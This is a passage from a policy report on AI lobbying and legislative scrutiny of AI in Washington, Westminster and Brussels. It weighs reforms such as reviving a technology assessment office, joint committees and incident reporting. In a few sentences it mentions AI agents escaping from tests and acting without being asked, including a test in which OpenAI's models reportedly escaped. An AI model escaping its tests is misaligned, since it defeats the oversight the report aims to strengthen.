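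These are only two laws, chosen because they passed. Other bills with sympathetic victims and powerful sponsors have failed, so the comparison can suggest what helps a bill pass, but not how much.

### What lobbying buys

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in Washington at least once in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady searched disclosure forms for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings they counted.

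Many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects, and most of their clients are not AI developers. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had 51 lobbyists on the list, more than Google. But the search missed lobbyists who described their work in vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure".

| Spending in the United States | Amount | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying firms' earnings from AI work, 2025 | Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government |
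| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |
| Lobbying by Meta on all subjects, July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |

The earnings are from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the three companies spent 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The figure for Meta is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the last row is from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of that money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't have to name their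 donors.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their figures don't establish this. Congress had no frontier AI law in 2022 either, when far fewer people lobbied on the subject. Bills also attract lobbyists, so Congress's growing interest probably caused some of the increase.

Companies disagree about how much to regulate AI. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic and OpenAI were backing opposing bills in Illinois. The bill OpenAI backed would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, while Anthropic's would have required them to publish safety plans. Anthropic's federal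 lobbying that spring also covered AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

The industry does not always win, either. Several large technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and it has not done so. Lobbying may have more effect earlier, when sponsors decide what to leave out of a bill. The drafters of the Take It Down Act avoided Section 230. That may have been the industry's biggest success on the bill, but no vote in Congress records it.

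The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the technology industry's declared spending on lobbying in Brussels at about €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. This covers all digital policy, not only AI. Britain has no comparable figure, because its official register leaves out companies' own staff and covers only lobbyists who work for outside clients, who don't have to declare what they earn. Government departments publish lists of who ministers met, but usually describe the discussion in only a few words.

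Lobbyists encourage the fear of losing an AI race, but it can exist without them. A member may sincerely believe that strict rules would help China, or that companies would keep their best models out of Britain. This fear applies to laws on the most capable models and hardly at all to laws against fake nudes, which helps to explain why the laws against fake nudes passed. They could also have passed because members cared more about fake nudes, so their passing doesn't show which explanation is right.

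### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics complain instead that politicians hear too much about the gravest risks. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in reply why people should not worry about both.

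The critics' theory is reasonable. If attention is scarce, an hour spent on superintelligence takes an hour away from hiring software that discriminates. AI companies might benefit most from the switch, since they would rather discuss a hypothetical disaster than a faulty product.

The best-known test of whether attention to existential risk distracts from current harms is an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, who showed people news headlines about AI. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. That caveat matters here because a reader can worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee can fit both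 into its limited hearing time. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises, including the claim that talk of extinction makes political leaders focus their bills on future AI. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown.

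There is some evidence that present harms get crowded out in government bodies. AISI leaves bias to others, and the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice made many risks to fundamental rights optional to consider. In both cases, people had to decide where to direct limited effort and gave present harms lower priority.

In the legislatures, present harms have mostly drawn attention away from the gravest risks. They filled most of the December 2025 debate on dangerous AI, and in July 2026 child safety took the Senate committee time that Cruz had set aside for frontier AI. In Brussels, the Digital Omnibus added a ban on nudifiers but left the duties on systemic risk unchanged. When an MP pressed Kanishka Narayan in May 2026 about relying on voluntary commitments, he cited the new power over chatbots as part of his answer on existential risk (Westminster Brief).

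Work on one cause can also help the other. In the same exchange Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's early testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. A rule made in response to those images might also apply to the gravest risks. Some peers care about both. Clement-Jones and Cass spoke in Lord Fairfax's debate on superintelligence, Hunt opened one of his own, and all three later voted on the chatbot clause in March.

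### Which explanations fit which legislature

Unwillingness fits Britain best. The government took 73 days to get a power over chatbots but went almost two years without introducing the frontier AI bill it had promised. Lack of time is a real obstacle for backbenchers such as Alex Sobel, but less so for ministers, who control the timetable. Ministers are unwilling chiefly because they fear that companies or Washington would cut off access to new models, so the race explanation fits as well. Disagreement matters less, because a government with a majority can choose one version of a bill and pass it, as this one did over Kidron's objections.

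The European Parliament passed the AI Act, but its scrutiny since then has been weak. Lack of time or expertise does not seem to be the reason, since members know the subject unusually well and amended the Act quickly when they had a deadline. The main obstacle, which none of the five explanations covers, is that the Commission enforces the Act, receives the companies' answers and is the only body that can propose changes. Fear of falling behind explains why the Commission used that last power to lighten the Act.

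Lack of expertise is generally a poor explanation for missing laws. Congress has several times as many committee staff as either of the other two legislatures, yet it has no frontier AI law. Ministers can also legislate without much expertise if they first take the power to make rules and work out the details later, as they did with chatbots. Staff shortages better explain weak questions.

Disagreement over the remedy is the explanation that best fits Congress. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Take It Down Act in the Senate, as the Senate Commerce Committee notes, and it became law four months after they reintroduced it. In 2026, in the same Congress and with Cruz still chairing the committee, they negotiated over frontier AI with the majority leader's help and reached no agreement. Their staff and powers had hardly changed. An election was closer, which left them some weeks less, but they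 were also trying to settle how far the government should be able to control a private company's product. Better technical advice might have helped with part of that, such as who should run the tests, but it would not have settled how much power to give the commerce secretary.

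## Which reforms would give AI more scrutiny?

Most reform proposals would give legislators more technical advice. A few would require ministers and members to return to a subject on fixed dates, which probably matters more where they are unwilling to do so.

### A new technology office, or a bigger GAO team

In late October 2026 five members of the House introduced a bill to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, is the lead sponsor, and the others include Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, who both worked on the frontier AI bills. In the sponsors' joint announcement, Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Sean Casten of Illinois says he can judge energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise on cybersecurity.

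Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff might be scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry, serving for up to a year. Two weeks is too short for original research, but long enough to explain to a senator how developers normally seal off a test environment and what tends to go wrong. An engineer on leave from an AI company could have a conflict of interest, because they would be returning to that company. Academics would mostly avoid that problem, but fewer of them have worked on the largest models.

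The bill does not set a budget. Supporters last asked for $6 million, according to Will. OTA's final budget, worth $45 million today, paid for 143 people, so $6 million would pay for about nineteen. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. Nineteen people could answer members' questions, but they could not match OTA's average of more than thirty reports a year.

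Supporters argue that the office would pay for itself. The Brennan Center cites Senator Chuck Grassley's claim that one OTA study, of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration, saved $368 million. That is nearly seventeen times OTA's last annual budget. Grassley also credited OTA with helping to save $60 billion through its research on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which subsidised substitutes for oil. That claim is generous, because falling oil prices had given Congress another reason to close the corporation. Advice on AI risks would rarely produce measurable savings.

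In 2023 the Brennan Center proposed a hub of about 100 specialists inside GAO's science team. The specialists would find outside experts, screen them for conflicts of interest and explain the experts' research to any member who asked, whereas OTA worked mainly for committees and their leaders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes a similar hub.

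A hub in GAO could probably start sooner than a new agency, but it would face the same political opposition as GAO. The House's spending bill for 2027 would cut GAO's budget and stop the agency from suing over money the president refuses to spend, unless Congress passed a resolution allowing the lawsuit, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) explains. A separate office would avoid that dispute, but Congress defunded OTA even though it was a separate agency.

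The main objection to all these plans is that Congress doesn't want them. Earlier bills to revive OTA failed, and Kevin Kosar told Transformer that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes. House committees asked for 14 percent more money for 2027, but the House bill would give them 5.4 percent less. Takano's bill will lapse on 3 January. A new version should have a better chance, because Democrats will then control both chambers and four of the current bill's five lead sponsors are Democrats.

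A committee could borrow a specialist from GAO's science team for the month before a hearing on rogue agents, a cheaper measure that needs no new law. FedScoop reports that the Committee on House Administration borrowed one to help it understand AI, and that such loans used to be common but are now rare. GAO is shrinking, but it would lose only a month of one person's time.

### A single committee for AI

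Responsibility for AI is spread over so many committees that the Brennan Center wants each chamber of Congress to create a technology committee. This would cost little, but the chairs of about ten existing committees would have to give up some jurisdiction, and they are among the people best placed to block the change.

In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee nuclear power. It had nine members from each chamber and, unlike any other joint committee, could send bills to both. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which both ran and regulated the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". That gave its members better access to a dangerous technology than any legislator now has to frontier AI. But the committee was one of the specialist communities that Baumgartner and Jones described. Its members came to promote nuclear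 power as much as they supervised it, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A joint AI committee would need some members who were sceptical of the industry, and limits on how long members could serve.

In the Lords in June 2026, Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, suggested a narrower reform, a cross-party committee of both Houses to take evidence on the proposals in an AI bill. He had sat on the committee that examined the draft of the Communications Act 2003 and called it "one of the great experiences of my life", according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Harding preferred a commission like Warnock's, which would take longer, followed by a green paper and a white paper (government documents that set out first ideas and then firm plans).

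Lord Harper worried that Parliament would repeat its experience with the Online Safety Act and still be discussing AI legislation in seven years' time. The precedents suggest that the committee stage is rarely the slow part. The last column counts the time from the government's first policy paper or, for embryo research, from the appointment of Warnock's committee.

| Law | Early scrutiny | Time to become law |
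|---|---|---|
| Communications Act 2003 | Joint committee, about 3 months | 2½ years |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Joint committee, about 5 months | 6 years |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 | Warnock committee, 2 years | 8 years |

A harder problem is that a joint committee needs a draft to examine, and the government has said it wants an international agreement first. But ministers intend to write regulations under the new power over chatbots and, if the cyber security bill passes, under its clause on AI suppliers. Parliament can accept or reject regulations but can almost never amend them, so members have the most influence while the text is still a draft. A joint committee to examine those drafts would need a few staff for a few months. It would also address the complaint that ministers added the cyber clause too late for anyone to study it.

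### Inquiries that report in series

Liam Byrne's committee in the Commons has already adopted this reform with its open-ended inquiry into AI. The model for it is the Public Accounts Committee, which has examined government spending since 1861. The Treasury answers each of the committee's recommendations and later publishes updates on whether departments have done what they agreed to, so officials know that somebody will check.

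The Public Accounts Committee can work like this because the National Audit Office, with several hundred staff, does its research. Byrne's committee has no equivalent. The audit office could help by examining whether AISI has the people and access it needs, but it audits public bodies and has no right to inspect OpenAI.

Companies may also learn to send witnesses with smooth answers. A series of hearings helps because the committee can return to the same question. If a company told MPs in October that it was improving the monitoring of its agents, they can ask in April what it changed. Members don't need much technical knowledge to notice if they get the same answer.

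The format requires almost no resources, but it depends on one chair's interest. A general election, a reorganisation of government departments or a new chair could end the inquiry. Dame Chi Onwurah's committee lost its AI remit through a decision it had no part in.

### Reports, deadlines and expiry dates

Other reforms would keep working after an interested chair had left. Byrne's committee and the sponsors of several American bills want developers to report serious incidents to a regulator or government department. That body could then pass the reports to the legislature. California has adopted a weak version of this. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must send legislators a yearly summary of reported incidents, without naming the companies.

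The nuclear industry has a longer record of incident reporting. Since the mid-1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to report to Congress on "abnormal occurrences", meaning events significant for public health or safety. The reports were quarterly at first and are now annual.

Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut off cooling water too early. The regulator knew, but nobody warned the operators of similar reactors. Eighteen months later the same mistake turned a stuck valve at Three Mile Island into America's worst commercial nuclear accident. A yearly summary would be too slow for AI, because a developer may release several models between one report and the next. Sending each report to a committee chair within days would work better. Companies would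 object that the details could help attackers, but legislators in both countries already read secret intelligence under strict rules.

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 combines several of these devices. It requires legally binding limits on emissions for five-year periods, set about twelve years ahead. The independent Climate Change Committee must report to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must reply by mid-October. The committee has a few dozen staff and costs a few million pounds a year.

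The Act's record is fairly good. Britain met its first three limits, and its emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, though much of the fall came from the 2008 recession and the closure of coal power stations. The committee has reported bluntly on shortfalls, and in 2024 it found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. The Act's duties also let campaigners take the government to court, where judges ruled in 2022 and 2024 that its plans fell short of them. But the Act doesn't require Parliament to debate the committee's reports, and a later Parliament can repeal it, as the Conservatives promised in 2025 to do.

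A similar law for AI might have AISI report to Parliament each summer and ministers reply each autumn. AISI would first need to be independent of those ministers, as it would have been under Lord Tarassenko's unsuccessful bill. According to Parallel Parliament, the bill would also have had AISI advise both Parliament and the government. Loss of control would be harder to track than emissions because it has no unit equivalent to tonnes, but AISI could still count some things, such as how many new models it tested before release and how many agents escaped from tests.

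A law can also force Parliament to make a decision. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in a few days in March 2020, on condition that the Commons vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. On the day of the first vote, 30 September 2020, rebel Conservative backbenchers had enough leverage to get a promise that MPs would vote on major national restrictions, where possible, before they took effect. The House then renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 after a ninety-minute debate. The effect was short-lived, and a year later the House renewed them without a vote. The votes also didn't cover the lockdowns, which ministers had imposed under an older Act that had no such condition. An annual vote on the cyber bill's AI clause would similarly not cover models still in testing.

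Expiry dates are stronger and riskier, because opponents can end a law by doing nothing. The American law that protects companies from being sued when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025. The government shut down that night, and Congress didn't restore the law for six weeks, though few members opposed it. For safety rules, a compulsory vote that leaves the law in force if nobody acts seems better. An expiry date suits a ban on state AI laws, because its supporters would have to return and defend it.

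### What AI could save

Legislatures could also try to help their existing staff do more by giving them AI tools. In March 2026 Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, asked the US House for $1 million to set up a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH). Its six staff would teach members' offices and committees to use approved AI tools (Wilson 2026, *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The office would not assess the risks of AI.

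Microsoft delivers the training the House already offers, and an advantage of C-TECH is that it would have nothing to sell. Wilson's model is the House's whistleblower office. The Brennan Center reports that the office held 49 training sessions for staff from 135 offices in its second year. This shows that a small office can reach many people, but it is weaker evidence that staff will use what they learn. An aide who has watched an AI agent do something she didn't ask for might also put better questions to its developer.

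Wilson also wants $650,000 for eight support agencies, including CRS, to compare AI products, and $500,000 to speed up the House's security reviews, which can take more than a year. By then the developer will usually have replaced the model under review. She criticises the Library of Congress for saying that CRS cannot tolerate a single false statement or bad citation. She argues that holding AI to that standard would leave an expensive system unused while thousands of bills go without summaries. She has a point, because human analysts make mistakes too, and a good summary that somebody has checked informs a member better than no summary. The American Governance Institute's *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026) also urged CRS to modernise while protecting genuinely confidential work.

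AI would probably save the most staff time on routine work. If it saved two minutes on each of the 81 million messages Congress receives in a year, it would free 2.7 million hours, equal to about 1,350 full-time jobs or an eighth of the staff in members' personal offices. But members might not spend that time on AI policy, and constituents and lobbyists can use AI to send more messages.

AI is most useful to scrutiny as a way to compare documents. A clerk could ask a model to list every change between two versions of a company's safety framework, or every point on which the company's evidence to Byrne's committee differs from what it published for California. The clerk can check each item against the originals in an afternoon, while finding them without the model might take weeks.

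These reforms would not give members more time to question witnesses or make two parties agree on a bill. They also would not get MPs the logs from the test in which OpenAI's models escaped, because OpenAI holds the logs and a select committee has no practical way to make an American company hand them over.
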